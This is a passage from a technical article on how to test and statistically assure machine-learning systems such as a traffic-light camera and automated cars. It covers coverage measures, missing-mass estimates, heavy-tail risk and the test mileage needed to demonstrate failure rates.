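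Christensen and colleagues tested this on data for a future system that helps pilots avoid collisions, using 622,110 recorded states for its vertical component and 385,925 for its horizontal one. The true domain was known, so they could score the result on a million sample conditions. More than 99% of the samples the method accepted were truly inside the domain, compared with 79% for the vertical component and 74% for the horizontal one if it had accepted every sample. But at the threshold meant to exclude 10% of future records, the method accepted only 59% of the vertical samples that were truly inside and 46% of the horizontal ones.

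These figures are compatible because the 10% refers to new records from the same source, while the samples were spread much more widely. The recorded data had no aircraft in large parts of the domain, so the method had no basis for including those parts. A developer could use the shortfall to decide where to collect more data.

A simpler method is to draw a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the records. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of conditions from a region that the researchers had excluded from the vertical system's domain. The new method accepted 4%, or about 0.6% once it had that region's points as examples of what to exclude. The new method's results are less stable with sparse data in more dimensions. In a five-dimensional test at a fixed threshold, changing one width setting moved the overlap with the true domain from at most 3% to as much as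 59%.

The method's most serious limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that it finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. The derived ODD therefore includes dangerous conditions in which pilots often flew and excludes valid conditions that nobody recorded. The method cannot replace the top-down analysis, but it gives experts a specific ODD to correct.

### Counting combinations

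Once the attributes are chosen, the simplest measure of coverage is the share of all combinations of their values that have data. For the shop, the listed values give 5 × 5 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 1,400 combinations. AIST's text gives 700, which is the product without the attribute for nearby events. Both numbers are small compared with those for real systems, which according to AIST may have ten or more attributes and thousands or millions of combinations.

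Software testers have long dealt with this by covering combinations of a few attributes at a time. Pairwise coverage requires every value of each attribute to appear at least once with every value of each other attribute. The shop's table has ten pairs of attributes, and their values form 205 pairs:

25 + 35 + 20 + 10 + 35 + 20 + 10 + 28 + 14 + 8 = 205

The first term counts the pairs of day and weather (5 × 5), the second counts the pairs of day and time (5 × 7), and so on. A single test, such as a snowy Monday noon in winter with no event, covers ten of these pairs. Covering every pair takes at least 35 tests, because each test contains only one combination of day and time. A well-arranged set of 35 is enough, which is 2.5% of the full table.

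Pairwise testing needs fewer tests but leaves many combinations of three values untested. A pairwise set will include heavy rain in the evening, an event in the evening, and heavy rain during an event, but not necessarily all three together, when a crowd may run into the shop for shelter. Three-way coverage would include that case, but covering all 881 combinations of three values takes at least 175 tests. Each test covers ten of these combinations, so the 35 pairwise tests can cover at most 350, or about 40%.

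These measures have a common definition. Let *I* be a set of attributes, V(I) the allowed combinations of their values, and T(I) those combinations that occur in at least one test. The projection coverage of *I* is:

C(I) = |T(I)| ÷ |V(I)|

The vertical bars mean "the number of". The word "projection" is apt because the tester ignores all other attributes, much as a shadow ignores depth. The *k*-way coverage adds up every set of *k* attributes:

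Cₖ = Σ |T(I)| ÷ Σ |V(I)|, with both sums over all sets *I* of *k* attributes

Pairwise coverage is C₂, and C₅ for the shop is coverage of the full table. A learned model usually needs more than one example per combination, so a tester can set a minimum number *m* and give partial credit below it. If n(c) is the number of examples of combination *c*, then:

C(I, m) = Σ min(n(c), m) ÷ (m × |V(I)|), with the sum over all combinations *c* in V(I)

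For the Tokyo camera, three lamp colours and six kinds of weather give 18 combinations, each needing at least 100 images. If 17 combinations meet that minimum and red in snow has only 10 images, coverage is (1,700 + 10) ÷ 1,800 = 95%, since images above the minimum don't count. Coverage is high even though the missing images are of the situation most likely to kill someone, so a coverage report should list the gaps as well as the total.

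AIST makes the requirement stricter for greater risks. At its first level of data design, developers prepare cases for the main risk factors and for serious combinations of them. At the second, they provide pairwise coverage of particularly important risk factors. At the third, they choose a standard, such as pairwise or three-way coverage, based on the severity of the risk. AIST does not specify what developers should do beyond that for its three highest safety levels.

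### Impossible and rare combinations

Some combinations in a table never occur, and a tester who keeps them can never reach full coverage. Excluding snow in summer removes 5 × 7 × 2 = 70 situations from the shop's table, leaving 1,330, but it removes only one of the 205 pairs. Testers have to apply the exclusion while they generate the tests. If they delete an impossible test afterwards, they also lose the other nine pairs in it, and some of those may occur in no other test.

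The combination of snow and spring has to stay on the list of possible conditions, because it sometimes snows in Tokyo in spring. AIST has developers list all attributes and values first, then use the system's requirements to identify the impossible combinations. If they skip this step, nobody can later tell whether a combination with no data is acceptable. Calling a combination impossible because there are no data for it raises coverage by shrinking |V(I)| and leaves the gap out of the report.

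If a team needs examples of spring snow but cannot find enough, AIST lets it loosen the coverage standard, provided it records what the looser standard leaves out and checks that separately when testing the whole system. For example, the team might spray a lamp with artificial snow on a test track. This is a sensible compromise as long as the people who run the test still have the record.

### Coverage of driving scenarios

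An attribute table describes conditions but not what other road users do over time, which causes much of the danger in driving. Scenarios add this behavior. In a cut-in scenario, for instance, another car moves into the lane ahead, and the parameters include its speed, the gap it leaves and how hard it then brakes. Companies and research institutes collect scenarios from recorded traffic and store them in databases, from which developers draw tests.

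De Gelder and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database…*, distinguish between covering the operational design domain and covering everything relevant in the driving data. The second kind of coverage is incomplete if the extraction software misses a relevant moment because it fits no scenario category. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Their measures reached 100% under certain conditions, and otherwise showed which data or scenarios would fill the gaps. Because the recordings contain only some German motorway traffic, full coverage of them doesn't show whether the database covers other settings, such as a junction in Tokyo.

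The parameters are harder to cover because they can be combined in so many ways. If a scenario has ten parameters and a tester divides each into five ranges, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million for a single type of scenario. Testers can instead learn the joint distribution of the parameters from real data and generate plausible variations from it. SAFR-AV, a method published in 2023, does this for manoeuvres such as lane changes. This avoids wasting tests on physically absurd combinations, but any gaps in the data carry over to the tests.

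Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, ran workshops with 21 practitioners at one long-established car maker to find out what they thought of such work. Four of them proposed twelve open questions about testing, half of which concerned completeness in general. Five then rated all twelve for importance and urgency. Two questions tied for first place, with 4.4 out of 5. One was how to argue that testing is complete for an end-to-end system, in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Such a system has fewer separate components, like a traffic-light classifier, that a tester can examine using an attribute table for each.

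Song and colleagues then searched 1,389 papers and found 17 that addressed the two top questions for end-to-end driving. Sixteen were about generating critical scenarios, which are chosen because the car is likely to fail in them. Only one, the SAFR-AV paper, was about completeness. This count overstates how neglected coverage is in general, because the review excluded papers that did not explicitly deal with end-to-end systems. It still suggests that research on finding failures is much further along than research on when to stop looking for them.

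The practitioners found SAFR-AV highly relevant because they already use real driving data to guide their coverage. They still could not answer basic questions, such as what target to set, how much coverage they could realistically achieve, and how a coverage figure relates to safety.

### Coverage in a model's feature space

Tables and scenario parameters depend on distinctions that people thought of, but testers can also use distinctions that a network has learned. Each layer of an image classifier turns the image into a list of numbers, called the image's features. Images that the network treats as similar have similar features, so a tester can treat each image as a point in a space and look for regions without test images. One simple measure is the share of images sampled from real operation that have a test image within some distance *r* in this space. The sampled images without a near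 neighbour show what the test set lacks, including kinds of images that nobody has named.

This can also check the cells of an attribute table. For example, all the images labelled "daytime snow" may come from one street. For its strictest level, AIST suggests using feature extraction to check for unwanted correlations in the data within each case.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, examined whether more varied test sets find more faults. They used VGG-16, an image network, to extract features from the test images, and measured the volume that each test set spans in that feature space. They compared this with neuron coverage, a family of measures based on how many of a network's internal units the tests activate. Across four datasets and five models, test sets with more varied features tended to reveal more distinct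 faults, while neuron coverage was a poor guide. AIST lists neuron coverage as an optional check, and on this evidence developers should give it little weight.

Measuring coverage in a feature space can also miss gaps. If the Tokyo classifier's features don't reflect the thin crust of snow that dims a red lamp, they may place the crusted lamp right next to a clean one. The test set then appears to cover crusted lamps because the classifier doesn't distinguish them from clean ones. Using features from a different network helps only if those features reflect the crust.

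### Does higher coverage find more failures?

There is fairly good evidence that testing small combinations of conditions finds most faults in ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined fault reports to see how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 97% of the failures in medical devices, 93% in a NASA database system, 76% in a web browser and 70% in a web server. Up to three conditions accounted for 99%, 98%, 95% and 89%, respectively, and no failure needed more than six.

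The results for conventional software are weak evidence that three-way tests would find about nine in ten failures of a traffic-light classifier, mainly because the software faults were of a different kind. When a program mishandles a pair of inputs, it usually does so every time, so one test of the pair exposes the fault. But if a classifier misreads 2% of red lights in snow, one image of that combination has only a 2% chance of revealing the problem, and a tester needs about 149 independent images for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. At 149 images per combination, the minimum for pairwise coverage of the camera's table of colour, weather and day or night rises from 18 tests to about 2,700.

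Aghababaeyan and colleagues' result is more relevant to learned models, but it comes from image classifiers tested on research datasets, and a correlation across test sets does not establish that a particular level of coverage is enough. In driving, the practitioners Song and colleagues consulted considered the link between coverage and safety assurance unresolved. For now, a gap in coverage is a good reason to test more, but high coverage is only weak evidence that few failures remain.

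### When full coverage misleads

A team can change its coverage by redefining its categories, without adding or removing any images. Suppose the camera team has data for all 36 combinations of three colours, two times of day and six kinds of weather. Someone notices that all the snow images show powder, and splits snow into powder, sleet and snow stuck to the lamp. There are now 48 combinations, so coverage drops from 100% to 75%, even though the team knows more about its system than before.

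The best defence is to finalise the table before testing starts and to have someone other than the testers review it. At its higher levels, AIST requires developers to record why they chose their attributes, which at least lets an assessor question a suspiciously coarse choice. Merging two values is reasonable if tests show similar failure rates for both.

The coverage percentage also doesn't reflect how often each situation occurs. The camera team would have covered 35 of 36 combinations, or 97%, whether the missing one was red lights on sunny days or red lights in fog at night. The National Academies recommend public benchmark datasets that would divide a task into scenarios and assign a severity of harm to each. Developers would have to keep the risk below a limit across a range of possible scenario frequencies. This is a better target than the share of combinations covered, and it allows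 for uncertainty about the frequencies. But the National Academies also found that few such datasets exist, and any dataset would contain only the scenarios that somebody had thought to include.

The hardest problem is that a coverage table can be full and still omit the attribute that decides whether the system fails. Practitioners in the study by Song and colleagues had found that their perception system misses part or all of a pedestrian when the colour of the person's clothes blends into the background. A team could test every combination of weather, lighting, road type and speed with pedestrians in bright jackets and report 100% coverage. Moving from pairwise to three-way coverage wouldn't help, because the table has no column for clothing.

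Random sampling within each cell gives some protection against attributes missing from the table. If the team photographs whoever happens to walk past, the clothes will vary without anyone planning it, and a cluster of failures may reveal the missing attribute. Staged tests and simulations lack this advantage unless someone deliberately adds the variety. The first gap listed in the National Academies' research agenda is the need for better tools for specifying data requirements and collecting data to meet them. The National Academies also concede that it is difficult to anticipate how novelty will enter a system's environment. Even a careful team therefore needs to estimate how likely the system is to meet conditions outside its table.

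## How likely is a condition that nobody has seen yet?

ISO 21448 requires developers to prove that a car is sufficiently unlikely to meet scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe, according to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a study by the vehicle-testing standards association ASAM. A team's records contain some evidence about what is missing from them. For example, if the hundredth day of recording still turns up several new kinds of situation, the next day probably will too.

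### The Good-Turing estimate

The missing mass is the total probability of all kinds of situation not yet observed, so it is also the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it while working on the German Enigma cipher, and his colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) recounts that Turing had a simple demonstration of why the method works, but Good later forgot the details. *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) gives a short derivation.

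Suppose the Tokyo camera team has recorded *n* encounters with traffic lights and sorted them into kinds. It wants to know how likely encounter *n* + 1 is to be of a new kind. It can't observe that encounter yet, but it can take any one encounter out of the record and check whether the same kind occurs among the other *n* − 1. The kind is absent from the rest only if it appears exactly once in the whole record. If the team repeats this for every encounter, the number that would have been new is N₁, the number of kinds seen exactly once. The estimated missing mass is therefore:

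M ≈ N₁ ÷ n

If 60 kinds of condition each appear only once in 20,000 recorded encounters, the estimated chance that the next encounter involves a new kind is 60 ÷ 20,000 = 0.3%, or about 1 in 333.

The algebra gives the same result. If a kind has probability *p*, the chance that it appears exactly once in *n* independent encounters is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 encounters. So the estimate is slightly too high on average after *n* encounters, but with 20,000 encounters the difference is negligible.

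### How far off the estimate could be

Chang and colleagues used simulations to compare several published confidence intervals. A simple one that did well at 95% confidence also uses N₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice:

N₁ ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂) ÷ n

If the camera team saw 25 kinds twice, the margin is 1.96 × √110 ÷ 20,000, or about 0.1 percentage points. The missing mass is then probably between 0.2% and 0.4%.

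This interval is unreliable when a record has very few rare kinds. If no kind was seen exactly once or twice, the interval contains only zero, which would mean that nothing new could ever happen. When the square root is below 2, Chang and colleagues use an interval based on the Poisson distribution instead. If no kind was seen exactly once, the upper end of that interval is about 3.7 ÷ n, or 0.018% for 20,000 encounters.

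Both intervals are approximate and rely on assumptions about how the probabilities are spread. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a paper on why language models make up facts, uses a bound that holds for any distribution if the observations are independent. Under this bound, the probability that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n), where n is the number of observations. For 20,000 encounters and a 5% chance of error, ε is about 1.2 percentage points, which is four times the camera team's estimate. Some dependence on assumptions is unavoidable, because no estimator of the missing mass is consistent for every distribution, a result whose proof is cited in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014).

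### Adding the unseen part to a safety claim

The upper bound given earlier assumes that every unlisted situation causes a failure. The missing mass supplies the number for that part:

P(failure per encounter) ≤ P(failure in a known kind) + M

Suppose the first term, estimated from tests, is 0.001% for the camera. Using the upper end of the interval for *M* gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the total. The earlier allocation set a limit of one misreading in 40,000 approaches, or 0.0025%, so the bound is about 160 times too high. Nearly all of it comes from kinds of condition that nobody has seen. To bring the bound on the missing mass alone below the limit, the team would need about 148,000 approaches in which no kind appeared exactly once.

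The assumption is deliberately pessimistic. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that not every rare case is difficult, even if it never came up in development. A team could replace the assumption with evidence by recording whether the camera misreads each new kind the first time it appears. If it misread 6 of the last 60, the unseen part would fall from 0.3% to about 0.03%, which is still 12 times the limit, before any allowance for the small sample.

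The bound is also too generous because it counts a kind as known after one example, which is almost no evidence of how often the system fails on that kind. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) therefore propose measuring the total probability of all kinds with fewer than some minimum number of examples. With a minimum of five, this total was about 95% both for motion data from wrist sensors and for the main diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions. They conclude that machine-learning systems in general face such gaps.

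The two matching figures are weaker evidence than they look. Pal and colleagues chose how finely to divide movements and diagnoses, and 275 admissions spread over detailed diagnosis codes will leave most codes with only a few patients. They also calculated the figures from raw frequencies without the Good-Turing correction, so unseen kinds got a probability of zero. The measure is still useful because it lets a team count kinds it has tested only a few times as part of the unknown.

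### Software testing as a search for species

Ecologists face the same problem when they survey insects in a rainforest, and they have developed ways to estimate how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to software testing. In one experiment, Böhme ran a fuzzer, a program that generates huge numbers of test inputs, on a widely used image-processing library and counted each path that an input took through the code as a species.

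After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 ÷ 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. By 24 hours it had fallen to 0.8 in a million. Because no input had crashed the library, the chance of a new path was also an estimated upper bound on the chance that the next input would cause a crash. The time since the last new path was a nearly useless measure because it could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds.

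Böhme estimated the number of unseen paths with a formula called Chao1, which is approximately N₁² ÷ 2N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of paths seen once and twice. At 12 hours, with 70 paths seen twice, it gave 1,427 unseen paths and a total of 6,371. After a week the fuzzer had found only 5,392, and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408. The early overestimate is surprising because Chao1 is designed as a lower bound. It probably occurred because the fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier successful ones, so its samples are not independent.

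For the camera, Chao1 gives an estimate of 60² ÷ (2 × 25) = 72 unseen kinds. Their combined probability of 0.3% averages about 1 in 24,000 each, so the team would typically have to more than double its record to see any particular one.

Böhme's bound applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, in the proportions in which it generates them, so it does not give the crash rate in ordinary use. Likewise, an estimate from driving data gives the rate per encounter in use only if the data follow the operational profile.

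### When is a scenario collection complete?

Teams that collect driving scenarios need to know when to stop. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat this as the coupon collector's problem, the problem of how many packets a child must buy to get every football sticker. They take the known scenario types, add one imaginary type with a probability they choose, and simulate how many samples it takes to see every type at least once.

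If the imaginary type is much rarer than the rest, its probability determines how many samples are needed. Seeing a type at least once with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 samples if its probability is 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. In one example with 50,000 samples, Hauer and colleagues conclude with 99% confidence that they have not missed any type with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more. Three of their four test distributions were invented, and the fourth had only six types.

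This stopping rule limits the probability of each unseen type, but not their combined probability. In that example, a thousand unseen types with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each would all fall below the limit, yet the car would meet one of them in every 100 scenarios on average. A safety claim depends on the combined probability, so the Good-Turing estimate is the better basis for it.

The answer also depends on the choice of categories. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, trained a neural network to sort scenarios from the highD motorway recordings into categories, then applied the same stopping rule with an imaginary type of probability 1 in 1,000. The rule required 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253, because finer sorting creates rarer categories.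 Their 14,058 scenarios were enough only for the 64-category version. They had also balanced the data to make staying in lane, changing left and changing right about equally common, so even the known categories did not have their natural frequencies.

Others look for saturation, the point at which new recordings add little. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) presents a framework that represents each scenario by the speeds at which road users enter and leave it, and tests it on 13,599 such pairs from inD, a set of drone recordings of German junctions. The method counts a small area around each pair as covered, and a curve fitted to the growing total area put the dataset at 81.52% complete. The estimate depends on the size of the area around each pair, and is too high if that area is too large. The researchers also shuffled the scenarios to improve the fit, which hides any jump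 in novelty when recording moves to a new junction.

### Kinds, bursts and changing streets

A team can get almost any missing mass by changing its definition of a kind. If it treats every distinct image as a kind, nearly all kinds appear once and the missing mass is close to 100%. Sorting images only into "day" and "night" makes the missing mass practically zero, but the camera is no safer. The risk moves into the first term of the bound, where the team now has to know the failure probability for everything that can happen at night.

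Unusual combinations of ordinary things are especially easy to miss. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on a stop-sign pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, then drive on when the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign. A scheme that records only "person, pole, stop sign" puts both situations in the same category.

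The estimate also assumes independent observations, but rare conditions often come in bursts. If the camera records 20 snow-capped lamps on one morning and no more all year, that kind counts as seen 20 times and adds nothing to N₁, although the team has effectively seen it only once. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, correct for this dependence by ignoring an observation's neighbours when checking whether its kind occurs elsewhere. If 15 kinds in the camera's record each appeared 20 times within a single morning, all 300 encounters would count as new under this correction, and the estimate would rise from 0.3% to (60 + 300) ÷ 20,000 = 1.8%.

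Finally, the next encounter has to come from the same environment as the recorded ones. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Recordings from last year also can't include a delivery robot that first goes on sale next spring.

### The heavy-tail argument

A team that estimates the missing mass perfectly may still be unable to make it small. Philip Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary environments in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average. One has 100 kinds of surprise, and the other has 100,000 kinds, each much rarer. The table shows what happens in both over a billion miles of testing, assuming that surprises arrive independently and that engineers permanently fix every kind they see.

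| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between encounters with one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises expected if nothing were fixed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | almost certainly all 100 | about 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Average distance to the next surprise after the fixes | about 22 billion miles | about 1.01 million miles |

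In the second environment, the engineers fix nearly 1,000 problems but make the car only 1% better. Such an environment has a heavy tail, meaning that each rare kind of surprise is negligible but together they make up most of the risk. Halving the rate of surprises there would take about 69 billion miles. The fleet of 100,000 cars described earlier, averaging 30 miles per hour, would need more than six years to drive that far and would meet about 50,000 new kinds of surprise.

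A team can tell which of the two environments it is in by counting the kinds it has seen only once. The arithmetic is more certain than the claim that real roads resemble the second environment. Koopman himself puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and the toy model leaves out differences in severity.

### Replies to the heavy-tail argument

The argument depends on each fix removing only one kind of surprise. If training on one odd vehicle also teaches the system to handle 99 similar ones, the second environment behaves as if it had 1,000 kinds of surprise. After a billion miles, the average distance between surprises would rise to about 2.7 million miles instead of 1.01 million. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. But a fix can fail to cover even the case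 that prompted it. Koopman's later article cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

Developers can also search for unexpected failures before they occur on the road. Smith's *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* describes how the self-driving truck company Kodiak adds errors to the signals inside its simulated driving system and looks for those that lead to a collision. Through this search, Kodiak found that the system could misjudge the speed of a stalled vehicle, a failure the company estimates would have taken tens of thousands of miles of driving to appear. Nobody has to imagine the strange object that would cause the error, but the method doesn't measure how often such objects occur.

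A car that recognises a surprise can slow down or ask a remote human for help, and Koopman considers such help essential for robotaxis at present. But recognising a surprise is difficult because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Many cars can also meet a surprise at the same time, for instance when a power cut puts out the traffic lights across a city and hundreds of cars need help. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) warns that, because of such clustering, losses may not stay small between a problem's first appearance and its fix.

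Since some surprises will always remain, Koopman proposes in *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) that companies track how often surprises occur, both during testing and after release. The idea comes from software reliability growth models, which engineers have used for decades to predict remaining bugs from the rate at which they find new ones. A surprise here is a gap in the requirements or in the description of the operating conditions, so someone has to examine each incident and exclude ordinary programming mistakes. If surprises occur every hour in testing, the company should expect about the same rate after release. A later rise may mean that the system has become worse at handling novelty or that the streets have changed.

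Unlike a count of kinds, this rate doesn't require a complete classification of the environment, and it can reveal a change that old recordings cannot. But its accuracy depends on how closely the company attends to near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm. A company that investigates only crashes will record few of the surprises its cars meet.

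## What do test runs with few or no failures prove?

A team can test whether a finished system meets a limit on its failure rate by running it many times and counting the failures. The more runs the system completes without a failure, the stronger the evidence against a high failure rate, though this does not prove that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose the Tokyo camera misreads a red light with probability *p* on each approach, and the approaches are independent. It reads all of *n* lights correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the chance of 100 correct readings in a row is 37%, so such a run is weak evidence against a 1% failure rate. The chance of 300 in a row is just under 5%. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that would give the clean record a chance of exactly 5%:

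(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons, who may otherwise read too much into a complication rate of zero. By this rule, showing with 95% confidence that the camera meets its limit of one misreading in 40,000 approaches requires about 120,000 red lights without an error. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3.

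Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit. If a company tested only cameras with failure rates slightly above the limit, about one in twenty would pass even though none of them met the limit.

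The limit is also pessimistic by design, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose the camera has 12,000 clean approaches in each of ten equally common kinds of weather. The limit for each kind is 1 in 4,000, so the average of the ten limits is also 1 in 4,000, but pooling all 120,000 approaches gives a limit of 1 in 40,000.

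A camera that just meets its limit will usually fail this test, because it makes three errors on average in 120,000 approaches. To have a 90% chance of making no errors, a camera needs an error rate about 28 times lower than the limit. If its error rate is higher than that, the team needs a test plan that allows some errors.

### When some runs fail

After *k* failures in *n* runs, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have a chance of 5%. The exact binomial form is:

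Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with the sum over *i* from 0 to *k*

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* runs fail. When failures are rare and runs are many, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer and depends only on the expected number of failures, m = np:

Σ e⁻ᵐ × mⁱ ÷ i! = 0.05, with the same sum

Solving for *m* gives the table below. The upper limit on the failure rate is *m* divided by the number of runs, hours or miles.

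| Failures observed | Upper limit on expected failures, 95% confidence | Same, 99% confidence | Approaches needed to show 1 in 40,000 at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.61 | 120,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 6.64 | 190,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 8.41 | 252,000 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 13.11 | 421,000 |

A system that fails once in testing may still be safe, but proving it takes a test more than 50% longer than one with no failures. As failures accumulate, the upper limit on the failure rate also moves closer to the observed rate, from nearly five times that rate after one failure to about twice after five.

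These figures hold only if the team fixes the length of the test in advance. If it plans 120,000 approaches but extends the test to 190,000 after seeing one misreading, a camera exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass. Its overall chance of passing is then about 7.6% instead of 5%.

### Hours and miles

The EU's indicative criterion for automated vehicles is one death in ten million hours. According to a table in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), demonstrating such a rate takes 30 million hours of failure-free operation for 95% confidence, or 46 million for 99%. A hundred cars running day and night would take about 34 years to reach 30 million hours.

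The best-known calculation of this kind counts miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, took the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing that automated cars are no worse takes 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. Their results for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes assume 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour:

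| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance that the test detects this | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

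In the second row, a 95% interval of plus or minus 20% requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The third row is larger because the test has to distinguish between two similar rates. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and a car that is 20% safer about 43. Because these counts vary by chance, such a car would have only a 50% chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles. For a car that is 5% safer, it takes 215 billion miles, which the same fleet would need nearly 10,000 years to drive.

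Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic, because they treat the rate for human drivers as known and fixed. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported. However, they also note that a rule allowing automated cars to be slightly worse than human drivers could require less testing if the cars were actually better.

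*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies, Mobileye and Volvo, used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes 95% limits for zero to ten fatal crashes instead. The objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula, and it matters little at 5 billion miles, where the count is around 43. It matters much more for a car that is far safer than a human driver. By the Poisson table above, two deaths in 578 million miles would show a rate below the human one, and a car with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have about an 87% chance of two or fewer deaths over that distance. The amount of driving needed therefore depends heavily on how safe the car is.

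A larger fleet reduces the time needed in proportion to its size. Ten thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks, but they would already be operating as a public service before anyone had demonstrated that they were safe.

### The 1993 arguments against testing alone

Engineers of aircraft computers faced the same problem two decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

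Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failure. To give even odds of another billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen the program run for a billion.

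Both papers mostly examine whether other evidence can fill the gap. One candidate is the debugging record, because engineers might be able to extrapolate from a program's falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the fitted trend continued, the program would meet the flight computer's target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. By its 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later correction takes more testing and removes less risk.

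Another candidate is redundancy, in which several separately written programs vote on the output. If three programs each failed independently on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Tests also can't establish independence when failure rates are very low. Butler and Finelli note that if joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a team could test for 100 years and most likely see none.

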